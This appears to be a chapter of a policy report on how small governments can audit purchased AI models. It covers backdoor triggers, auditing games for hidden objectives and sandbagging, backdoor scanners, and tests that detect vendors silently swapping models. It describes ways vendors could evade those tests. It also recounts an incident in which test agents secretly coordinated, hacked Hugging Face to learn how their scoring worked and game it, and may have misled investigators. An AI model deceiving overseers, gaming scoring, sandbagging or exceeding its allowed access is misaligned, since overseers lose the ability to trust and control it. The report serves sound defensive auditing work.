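A foreign buyer has most reason to fear hidden behaviour. Researchers call the condition that sets it off a trigger, which might be a phrase, a topic or a customer's name. If someone planted the behaviour during training, they call it a backdoor.

Suppose the trigger appears in one input per million, and a ministry tests 10,000 inputs drawn at random. The chance that at least one contains the trigger is

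1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995

or about 1%. To have a 95% chance of meeting it once, the ministry would need about three million tests. At DeepSeek V4 Pro's listed price, three million questions and answers of the length a pensions chatbot handles would cost around $21,000, which many governments could afford. But no government has the caseworkers to grade three million answers, and a slightly biased answer may not look wrong even to a caseworker who reads it.

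The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the test inputs contain the trigger as often as real ones do. A rare phrase planted as a trigger may appear nowhere in the ministry's old files, but someone who knows it can still put it into a bid when they need it.

A tester who can guess the trigger is much better off, because comparing answers with and without it takes only a few hundred queries.

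### DeepSeek and politically sensitive terms

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of this kind. The American security company gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer, such as its industry or location. It tried 121 wordings and ran each task five times with each. It ran the model directly from its weights, so filters in DeepSeek's own app could not affect the results.

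When the instructions included no added detail, 19% of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote had security vulnerabilities. When they mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Western models almost always accepted these requests. Before some of its refusals, DeepSeek-R1 had written a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning.

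The refusals are hard to explain away, but the evidence on code quality is weaker. The Tibet figure comes from 250 answers to one of 121 wordings, and chance alone could produce one or two rises of that size among that many wordings. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong more generally, but an AI model graded the answers, and it was 91% accurate on a hand-checked sample of 85. A later attempt to repeat the result failed, though gersonkroiz warns in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* that differences in method may explain the failure.

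CrowdStrike says it can't establish what causes the insecure code. It thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write it. Training on official political positions may have taught the model to associate certain names with negative things, and this may have affected the code it writes. An auditor would need DeepSeek's training data and records to find out.

A ministry can run the same kind of comparison on any model without the vendor's help. It could choose names sensitive to its country's relations with the vendor's country, such as a disputed border region or a rival supplier, and see whether the quality of the model's work changes. The comparison won't find a trigger that nobody thought to test.

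### What happened when auditors went looking

To test how well auditors find unknown faults, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known of these auditing games in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training was scored and to conceal this, then gave it to four teams. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth had only API access.

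This result supports white-box audits, and people often cite it in their favour, but only one team worked through the API. The other teams had both the weights and the data, so the game can't show which of the two a buyer should ask for.

AI agents later played the same game in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 report by Trenton Bricken and colleagues. An agent with tools for examining the model's internals solved it 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents run in parallel raised the rate to 42%. A different agent, which already knew what behaviour to test for, told models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The tasks differ somewhat, but the gap suggests that auditing is much easier when the auditor knows what to look for.

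Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 planted behaviours between them, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour, succeeding if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best results, 52% to 58%, came from black-box tools in which a second AI model generated many varied prompts. Tools for examining the models' internals did worse. One of these tools, meant to make models more honest, often led them to admit to faults they did not have.

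The successful tools don't require access to the weights, but a buyer may still need the vendor's cooperation to use them. They made the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, write the user's side of the conversation, or begin its answer with words that the auditor had chosen. The researchers class all this as black-box access because it uses only inputs and outputs, but vendors often block it in their commercial services. A ministry could ask the vendor to allow it, which would put few of the vendor's secrets at risk. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate across tools was 51% for the easiest group and 22% for the hardest. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current model would probably do better.

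Auditors can also raise false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which a team from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tried to identify which of five models were sandbagging, which means performing below their real ability on a test. After 160 hours with access to the models' internals but no permission to train them, the auditors had classified one model correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three honest models, which the opposing team had given odd but harmless habits such as double negatives. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, about as well as they would have done by guessing.

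One technique from that game may still help a small buyer. When Taylor and colleagues trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question, the model recovered its full performance. A customer who can fine-tune a closed model through a cloud service, as Albania's AKSHI did with GPT, could in principle try this without seeing the weights. A sudden jump in the score would be a reason to ask questions, but it wouldn't prove sandbagging, because the same training sometimes improved the honest models too.

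Auditors have done much better against models that do not try to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game at Anthropic with three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. A human auditor correctly classified all five within two hours by reading selected conversations that an AI tool had produced. The tool's own summary identified only one saboteur, because the evidence on the other two got lost among some 2,100 conversations. The human auditor does this job for Anthropic's real releases, and a ministry that bought the same software would not get that experience with it.

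### Scanning a model for triggers

Several teams have tried to automate the search for planted triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that relies on the fact that a model tends to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor. The scanner prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then tests them as possible triggers, looking for fragments that draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually uniform. It doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

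Another method, in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights and compares the changes with those in clean models. Both methods need access to the weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that doesn't need them. It repeatedly feeds a model's output back to it as the next prompt, in the hope that the trigger will eventually appear. The table's figures for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

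| Method | Access needed | What it found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | 36 of 41 models with a fixed-response backdoor | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Comparing fine-tuning changes | Weights, plus clean models for comparison | Every planted backdoor | 2 of 6 clean models, then 0 of 6 after a correction |
| Feeding output back | Black-box | A trigger in about 2% of rounds, and none in one of six models | 2 in 1,185 rounds on clean models |

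Microsoft's scanner missed 12% of the poisoned models. The test included only 13 clean models, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, but a procurement model that quietly favours one bidder would give varying responses. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, and the strongest models are many times larger. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

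Both false alarms in the fine-tuning study came from clean models that the researchers had trained at a slower rate than the rest. The method had flagged an unusual training recipe as a backdoor. The same error could occur in an audit, because a foreign vendor's recipe will be unfamiliar to the auditor. The correction removed the problem for those six models, but six is too few to show that it works reliably.

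The black-box method can't support a decision about a single model. On one version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, it found one trigger in 190 rounds, but it also reported two in 193 rounds on a clean version. A model's outputs can also contain little trace of a planted behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 outputs generated without a prompt by a model with a planted behaviour had anything to do with that behaviour.

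Only the vendor, or someone it gives access to, can run the better backdoor scanners on a closed model. A clean result would rule out some crude backdoors, but it would not justify promising parliament that the model has none.

### What only the vendor's records show

To answer some questions, such as where its citizens' data go, a ministry needs outside-the-box access, in this case to the vendor's records. It can't answer them by inspecting the model's weights or by running test queries, no matter how many it runs.

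Records can also reveal a bad design decision before its effects are obvious. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 began weighting emotional reactions five times as heavily as a "like" in its news feed formula. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew the angry reaction were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An outsider with the formula could have questioned it much earlier without knowing anything about neural networks.

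For a government with few experts, the most valuable records are probably the vendor's own test results, because the ministry can use them to decide what to look for. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that background information helps auditors design better-targeted tests. If a test report mentions that the model tends to agree with users who are wrong, for example, the pensions office can write 50 questions that each contain a mistaken assumption, send them through its own portal and count how often the chatbot accepts the mistake. The vendor may leave out embarrassing results, however, and the ministry should ask which version of the model each result describes.

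## How can a buyer tell that the model in use is the model that was tested?

Vendors can change a service after a ministry has tested it. The ministry can notice most large changes for a few dollars a month, but proving that a closed model hasn't changed is possible only with the vendor's help.

### How a service changes under the same name

A model name in an API may identify a dated version, which should stay the same, or be an alias for whichever version the vendor currently recommends. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" went through ten releases in nineteen months. All nine developers in the study offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a list of which version each alias currently pointed to. A programmer can avoid the problem of an alias changing by using the dated name in the code.

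Even when a model's name includes a date, the vendor or host can still change the system prompt or the filters. It can also store the weights at lower numerical precision (quantisation), which makes the model cheaper to run but slightly alters its answers, or route some requests to a cheaper model. Some changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

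Test results can also depend on which company hosts the model. By default, Microsoft's Azure applies content filters that OpenAI's own API lacks, so tests on OpenAI's API would not fully describe Albania's Diella, which runs on Azure. Seven of the nine developers publish numerical results of safety tests, but Abraham and Bucknall found none that lets an outsider confirm that the model in use is the one that was tested.

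### How much notice vendors give

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. It reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. According to its list of retirements, it announced the retirement of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026 and will shut them down three months later, on 14 January 2027, which seems to depart from this policy.

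In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and customers of Claude Opus 4.5 are getting exactly 60. Anthropic also lists an earliest retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release, which helps buyers plan. Rwanda's three-year memorandum will probably outlast several of these models.

Retirement dates can differ between hosts. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service planned to keep offering Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API. A ministry therefore has to follow the schedule of the company that runs its model, which may not be the company that made it.

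When a model is withdrawn, the versions fine-tuned from it become unavailable too. OpenAI is also closing self-service fine-tuning on its own platform, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs. A state that has fine-tuned a model there may have to replace it with one it can't adapt in the same way.

Sixty days is enough to retest a pensions chatbot if the questions and answer key already exist, but very tight if they don't. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) proposes a checkpoint where the customer refuses an update until it passes tests for specific failures. In the paper's trials, such tests caught declines that overall scores missed. The customer can use this checkpoint only if it knows about the update.

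### Comparing new answers with old ones

Since a model's answers vary from run to run, the buyer needs to know whether two batches differ by more than chance would produce. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built a test for this:

1. Send 25 prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the service, about ten times each.
2. Compare the answers to each prompt position by position. If both batches come from the same model, answers from different batches should resemble each other about as much as answers within one batch.
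3. Mix the two batches, deal the answers at random into two new piles and measure the difference again. Do this 1,000 times. If only five of the random splits produce a difference as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.5%, and chance is a poor explanation.

In simulations, the test caught a typical alteration, such as lower precision, about 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven of the services gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published.

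This worked because anyone can download Llama. A closed model has no public reference, so a buyer can only compare the service's outputs with those it recorded earlier, which Gao and colleagues suggest as a way to detect change over time. The ministry should make these recordings during the acceptance test and through the same channel. A later match means that the service still behaves much as it did then, but doesn't show that the vendor was supplying the advertised model.

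The one partial exception is that a buyer can check whether a supposedly proprietary model resembles an open-weight one. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number or colour, in four languages. Models give some answers much more often than others, in patterns that differ from model to model. The answers from one vendor's supposedly in-house flagship were statistically indistinguishable from those of an open-weight Qwen model. Bruckner doesn't allege fraud, but a government could run the same comparison before paying for a "national" or "sovereign" model.

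### What the newer tests can detect

Bruckner's checks need about 240 one-word answers and cost a few cents at most. With that many answers, the test would reject about 9.5% of services that run the tested model and accept about 9.5% of those that run a different one. These error rates are too high to support an accusation, but low enough to help a buyer decide what to investigate. The test also doesn't cover models that always reason before they answer.

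Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) do better in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* by recording a much larger baseline. They ask five simple multiple-choice questions 1,000 times each, then repeat each question 50 times for every later check. They tested all 240 possible swaps among 16 models. For the four models they studied most closely, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. However, those swaps were between different models, and a lower-precision copy of the same model would be harder to detect.

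Miao and colleagues also found that a new system prompt or output setting could trigger the alarm even when the model had not changed. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that text-based tests can wrongly flag honest providers for this reason, and instead examines which software tools a model uses. A ministry will mostly welcome the extra sensitivity, because it also wants to know when a prompt or filter changes, but it can't treat an alarm as proof that the vendor swapped the model.

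The cheapest method, from Chauvin and colleagues, uses prompts for which a model's first word varies between two options even when the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. A tiny change to the model makes it favor one of the two words, so 15 very short queries make a useful check. Over 23 days, they monitored 53 services and found lasting changes in eight. The host's public change log confirmed one of these changes, in which the host had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model.

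The method depends on the temperature setting, which vendors can remove. Anthropic dropped it from the October 2026 version of its API, so a customer using that version can't apply the method to Claude.

### How a vendor could pass anyway

A vendor could cheat by using a cheaper model for only some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried this against Gao's test with a lower-precision version of a large Llama model. When 20% of the answers came from the substitute, the test did no better than chance. *API-TAIL* (2026) aims to catch smaller shares of substituted answers by measuring how unlikely the claimed model would be to produce each answer. That requires the model's word probabilities, which a customer of a closed model usually can't get.

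More queries help, and in simulations by Miao and colleagues, 500 answers to each question were enough to estimate the share that came from a substitute model to within about two percentage points. For this estimate, the buyer needs recorded answers from the likely substitutes, but these are often the vendor's own cheaper models, which the buyer can buy access to through the same API.

A vendor could also recognise the test and send only those questions to the genuine model. Fifty requests in a row for a random number are easy to recognise. Bruckner suggests rewording the questions and mixing them with ordinary traffic, but has not tested whether rewording changes the results. Instead of rewording, a ministry can record baselines for 20 questions and use a different five each month.

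Most published evidence of substitution concerns companies that host or resell other developers' models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), for example, found that some unofficial resellers' answers differed measurably from those of the official models. A large developer that sells its own model to a government has more to lose if it is caught substituting another. Unannounced adjustments and accidents are more likely than deliberate substitution in that case, and simple checks should find many of them because nobody is trying to hide them from a test.

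### A monthly check for one programmer

The pensions office could adapt the method of Miao and colleagues as follows.

1. During the acceptance test, choose five questions with a few possible short answers and send each 1,000 times to the API, under the dated model name and with fixed settings. Spread the requests over a week to include busy and quiet hours. Save the answers, the date and the settings.
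2. Do the same through the portal, with the office's own prompt, documents and filters. A pensions chatbot may refuse to pick a random colour, so use short pension questions on which its wording varies.
3. Each month, send every question 50 times through each channel. That makes 500 queries.
4. For each question, count how often each answer occurs and compare the counts with the baseline.
5. If the difference is too large to be chance, repeat the check the next day. If it is still there, rerun the office's secret test cases and ask the vendor what changed.

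The fourth step takes a few lines of code. Imagine that a question has the following counts:

| Answer | Baseline (1,000) | This month (50) | Expected this month |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Online" | 600 | 18 | 29.4 |
| "By post" | 250 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Anything else | 150 | 16 | 7.9 |

To get the expected counts, the programmer pools both sets of answers and takes 50/1,050 of each answer's total. For every cell, including those in the baseline, the programmer then squares the gap between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count. The results add up to about 14.3. With three possible answers, an unchanged service would produce a sum that large only about 0.08% of the time.

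The threshold for raising an alarm should be strict, because two checks a month give 24 chances of a false alarm each year. If each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the office would get at least one in 71% of years. With a 1% chance, that falls to 21%. To keep the chance to about 1% when each check covers five questions, the programmer should raise the alarm only if at least one question has a p-value below 0.2%. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses a more refined method, which accumulates evidence over time and lets the tester stop whenever the evidence is strong enough.

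Comparing the two channels helps locate the cause. If only the portal's answers have shifted, the office should first look at its own prompt, documents and filters. If both have shifted, the cause is probably with the vendor or host.

Miao and colleagues put the cost of 250 direct queries at about five cents for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and slightly less for GPT-6 Sol. Both models cost $2 per million input tokens. If the portal adds 3,000 tokens of instructions and documents to each question, its 250 queries cost about $1.50, bringing the monthly total to roughly $1.60. The two baselines together cost a little over $30, and the office has to record them again whenever it accepts a new version. The programmer's time, perhaps half a day a month once the code works, costs far more.

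The office should get written permission before it starts testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, or restrict competing uses so broadly that they might cover benchmarking. When it writes for permission, the office can also ask to be told when the model changes, and a contract can require this notice.

### Asking the hardware

Attestation can provide much stronger evidence. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, designed to keep out even the machine's owner. When the program starts, the processor computes a hash of it, a short string that changes if any part of the program changes, and signs the hash with a key tied to the chip. The program can then hash the model's weights and include the result in the signed statement.

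The buyer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hashes with those from the day of the test. If they match, the same program has loaded the same weights, and the vendor never has to reveal the weights. Prompts, filters and routing outside the sealed area can still change.

Cai and colleagues point out that the buyer now has to trust the chip maker instead of the vendor. The main suppliers, Nvidia, Intel and AMD, are all American, so this does little to help a government that is worried about the United States. Somebody also has to read the program's code to confirm that it uses the weights it has hashed, and then check that the running software was built from that code. Governments faced this last problem, known as binary equivalence, earlier with telecom equipment.

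Protection adds little computing overhead. Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights on an Nvidia H100 chip, with and without protection. Protection reduced total output by 15% when the chip handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to commercial use.

Apple already uses attestation for its Private Cloud Compute servers, and Azure rents out protected machines with Nvidia chips. But a customer can't add attestation to somebody else's service, and none of the nine developers gave outsiders a way to match the running model to the tested one. The host Replicate comes closest in the survey by Abraham and Bucknall, because it labels each version with a hash of its contents. But without a signature from the hardware, the customer still relies on Replicate to run the version named on the label.

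Attestations can also be forged. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing under $1,000 to read a server's memory traffic. They extracted signing keys from Intel processors and forged attestations, which also undermined the protection of Nvidia's chips. The attack requires physical access to the server, which most hackers lack. But the host of a closed model has that access, and the host is one of the parties the buyer wants to check.

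### Asking for a mathematical proof

A cryptographic proof of inference lets a buyer check the model without relying on trusted hardware. The vendor first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. It then attaches a proof to each answer, showing that the committed weights produced it, and the buyer's computer checks the proof. A vendor that swapped the model could not produce a valid proof.

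The obstacle is the computing needed to generate proofs. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image classifier. By 2024, the zkLLM system could prove a run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. That was rapid progress, but the strongest closed models are far larger, and 15 minutes is too long to wait for a chatbot to say which pension form to file.

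Spot checks would be more practical. The vendor would commit to its weights and record every answer, and the ministry would later choose a few answers at random and ask the vendor to prove that they came from those weights. If the vendor had used another model for 5% of the answers, 60 randomly chosen proofs would have about a 95% chance of exposing it. Those proofs would take up to 15 hours of computing at zkLLM's speed, and much longer for a frontier model.

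## Who can audit on the state's behalf?

A ministry's own staff can test its chatbot's answers and watch for changes. The ministry needs outside help to examine a model's weights, read a vendor's records or challenge the vendor's engineers. Five kinds of organisation could do some of this work, and a small state will have the most trouble getting help from the best qualified.

| Candidate | Skill | Independence | Usual access | Price to a small state |
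|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private evaluators | High, mostly in dangerous abilities and deception | Depend on the developer's goodwill, and sometimes on its money | Public API; a few see unreleased models, documents and staff | Hundreds of thousands of dollars or more |
| Government AI institutes | High in a few countries | Free of the vendor, but serve their own government | Public and some unreleased models, some internal documents | Published results are free, but a foreign ministry can't order a test |
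| Universities | Strong on methods and statistics | Good, unless the vendor funds the research | Public API and open weights | Low |
| Certification bodies | Management procedures and computer security | The vendor chooses and pays them | The vendor's policies, records and staff | None, since the vendor pays |
| The state's audit office | Law, spending and records, with little machine learning | Strong towards the ministry | Its own government's files | Existing salaries |

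### Private evaluators

The field is very small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) estimates that specialist non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people to assess the most capable models. METR, perhaps the best-known private evaluator, has 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI models, has 15 to 20. The eight organisations that founded the AI Evaluator Forum, where evaluators coordinate their standards, are all in the United States or Britain.

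A few of these evaluators have had considerable access to AI companies' internal work. METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether its models might sabotage the company's work, including the evidence behind it. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to study the AI agents they run internally.

Most evaluators get only the access to a model that any customer has. Brundage and colleagues report that developers decide who gets more and set the terms in confidential contracts, which often restrict what the evaluator may publish. Evaluators rarely have more than a few weeks to do their work, and sometimes they have only days. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may lose access to the developer's next model, so even evaluators that take no money from the developer have a reason to soften their conclusions.

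OpenAI's newest programme shows how much the terms of access matter. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce as the organisations that would work inside the company. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

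Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and considers the four assessors credible, but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's promise. Six Apollo evaluators were to spend four months at OpenAI. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that by early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI calls a mischaracterisation. A ministry with an ordinary commercial contract can expect much less access than Apollo got.

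These evaluators also work mostly on cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and deception, which few ministries ask about. A pensions office would learn little from this work about whether a chatbot applies the pension rules correctly. It makes more sense to hire them to look for hidden behaviour or to check a vendor's technical claims.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

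In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. Roughly 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then took part in hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three had more access than most evaluators get and published the terms under which they worked.

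In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) answer seven questions that they had agreed with OpenAI, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned, and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added one of the seven, on whether the test's design had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

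The agreement excluded several questions that a regulator would probably have asked first: how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how much damage the agents did, and whether the company's planned fixes were adequate. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using message boards since May and kept attacking OpenAI's own systems after the period ended.

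OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. It says the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the team's observation was. That may well be true, but the three investigators had no mandate to check it.

Their access to evidence was limited too. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and interviewed nine of its researchers. They could request data but not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

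The original plan allowed only two days. During the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that Greenblatt later wrote that the investigators' understanding "shifted greatly" once they had the fuller data. If they had finished on schedule, they would have published a less accurate account without knowing it.

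They did find a good way to check whether the later data were complete. They drew 100 random messages from the message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated from the matches that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Financial auditors similarly pick payments from a bank statement and look for the invoices. A state auditor could draw 100 answers from a portal's log and ask the cloud host for its record of each.

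Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and three people could not read all this material, so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. The analysis used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators took no payment, but they could not have done the work in the time they had without those credits.

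OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out. Jackson and Ford object that the company decided who investigated it and what they saw. OpenAI's own account, published the same day as the investigators' report, mentions the investigation in one sentence and doesn't discuss its limits. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the investigation informed the company's own analysis and that OpenAI chose advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

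The outside investigation was still useful because its explanation of the agents' motives differed in emphasis from OpenAI's, and those motives help predict what such agents will do next. OpenAI describes agents looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, although it also discusses their interest in how the test was scored. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it.

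A small state could not have obtained this much access, but it can ask for the same disclosures whenever a vendor presents an outside audit. It should find out who chose the questions, what the auditors requested but did not get, and who could edit the report.

### Levels of assurance and their cost

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how far to trust it. Auditors get more access at each higher level.

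| Level | Duration | What the auditors get | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Undisclosed systems, practice that differs from the documents, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Grey-box access, decision records, some training data, interviews across the company | Problems in areas they did not sample, sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
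| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access, all training data, authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost estimates are very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable, and counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage assessment among its first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 in 2027 at the earliest. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of highly capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Several of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that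 would carry out such audits, so they have an interest in demand for the work but also know better than most people what it involves.

An AAL-1 audit would reach a modest conclusion. The paper's example is that auditors with three weeks of API access saw no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditors would also rerun a sample of the developer's tests and compare the audited model with the one in service. An AAL-2 report would therefore provide evidence on model substitution, which a ministry can investigate only indirectly.

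Even a very thorough audit at these levels would leave out much of what a ministry uses. The proposal covers companies that develop the most capable models and excludes those that only build applications on them, such as Albania's AKSHI. According to the paper, "configuration drift", such as a changed prompt or filter, can also make an audit's conclusions outdated. The ministry would still have to test its own application.

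Who pays for the audit also matters, because an auditor may go easy on a client it wants to keep. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues list alternatives, including payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator, and a levy on the industry, but find too little evidence to recommend one. A vendor can also pay while a government oversees the work, as happened with the British centre that inspected Huawei's telecom equipment. If a vendor offers to pay for an audit, the ministry should at least choose the auditor and receive the full report directly from it.

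### Government institutes and universities

The UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, far more than any private evaluator. The institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, have tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, in some cases with access to the models' written reasoning and to internal documents. Brundage and colleagues report that these tests uncovered safety problems, which the developers then fixed. The fixes benefit every customer, including governments that had no part in the tests.

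However, a ministry in another country can't tell these institutes what to test. They choose subjects that matter to their own governments, mainly national security, and publish only some of the results. They also aren't independent of the governments that fund them, so an American test of an American model does little to reassure a buyer worried about American influence.

Universities usually have less access but have still achieved a lot. Gao and colleagues at Stanford University found altered versions of Llama using only ordinary customer access and the published weights. Brundage and colleagues note that audits by academics and campaign groups have long influenced how companies behave. Academics are less suited to routine checks, because journals rarely publish repeated tests of the same system and the students who write the testing code leave when they graduate.

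The most useful academic for a small state may be a statistician at the national university who has never worked on AI but could design a pensions office's test and interpret the results in a few days. The ministry should ask whether the statistician's department receives money or free API credits from the vendor.

### What a certificate covers

Vendors often answer questions about safety with a certificate. A ministry is most likely to see ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, and SOC 2, an American report on how a service company protects its systems and customers' data.

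ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI. To be certified, an organisation must define which activities its management system covers, assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. Auditors from a certification body read the documents, interview staff and check samples of the records. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check every year.

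Such an auditor would ask whether the company has a procedure for testing models before release and follows it. The standard sets no minimum accuracy for the models, so a vendor could declare a customer's language outside the product's intended use and keep its certificate.

A SOC 2 report comes from an accounting firm. It always covers security, and the vendor can choose to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity". A Type 1 report assesses the design of the vendor's controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. The accountants might check, for example, whether the vendor closes the accounts of employees who leave and records who looks at customers' data.

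This is useful evidence about where citizens' data go, but not about whether the system's answers are right. "Processing integrity" means only that a system processes data completely and as specified, so a chatbot can faithfully process a question about pensions and still give the wrong retirement age.

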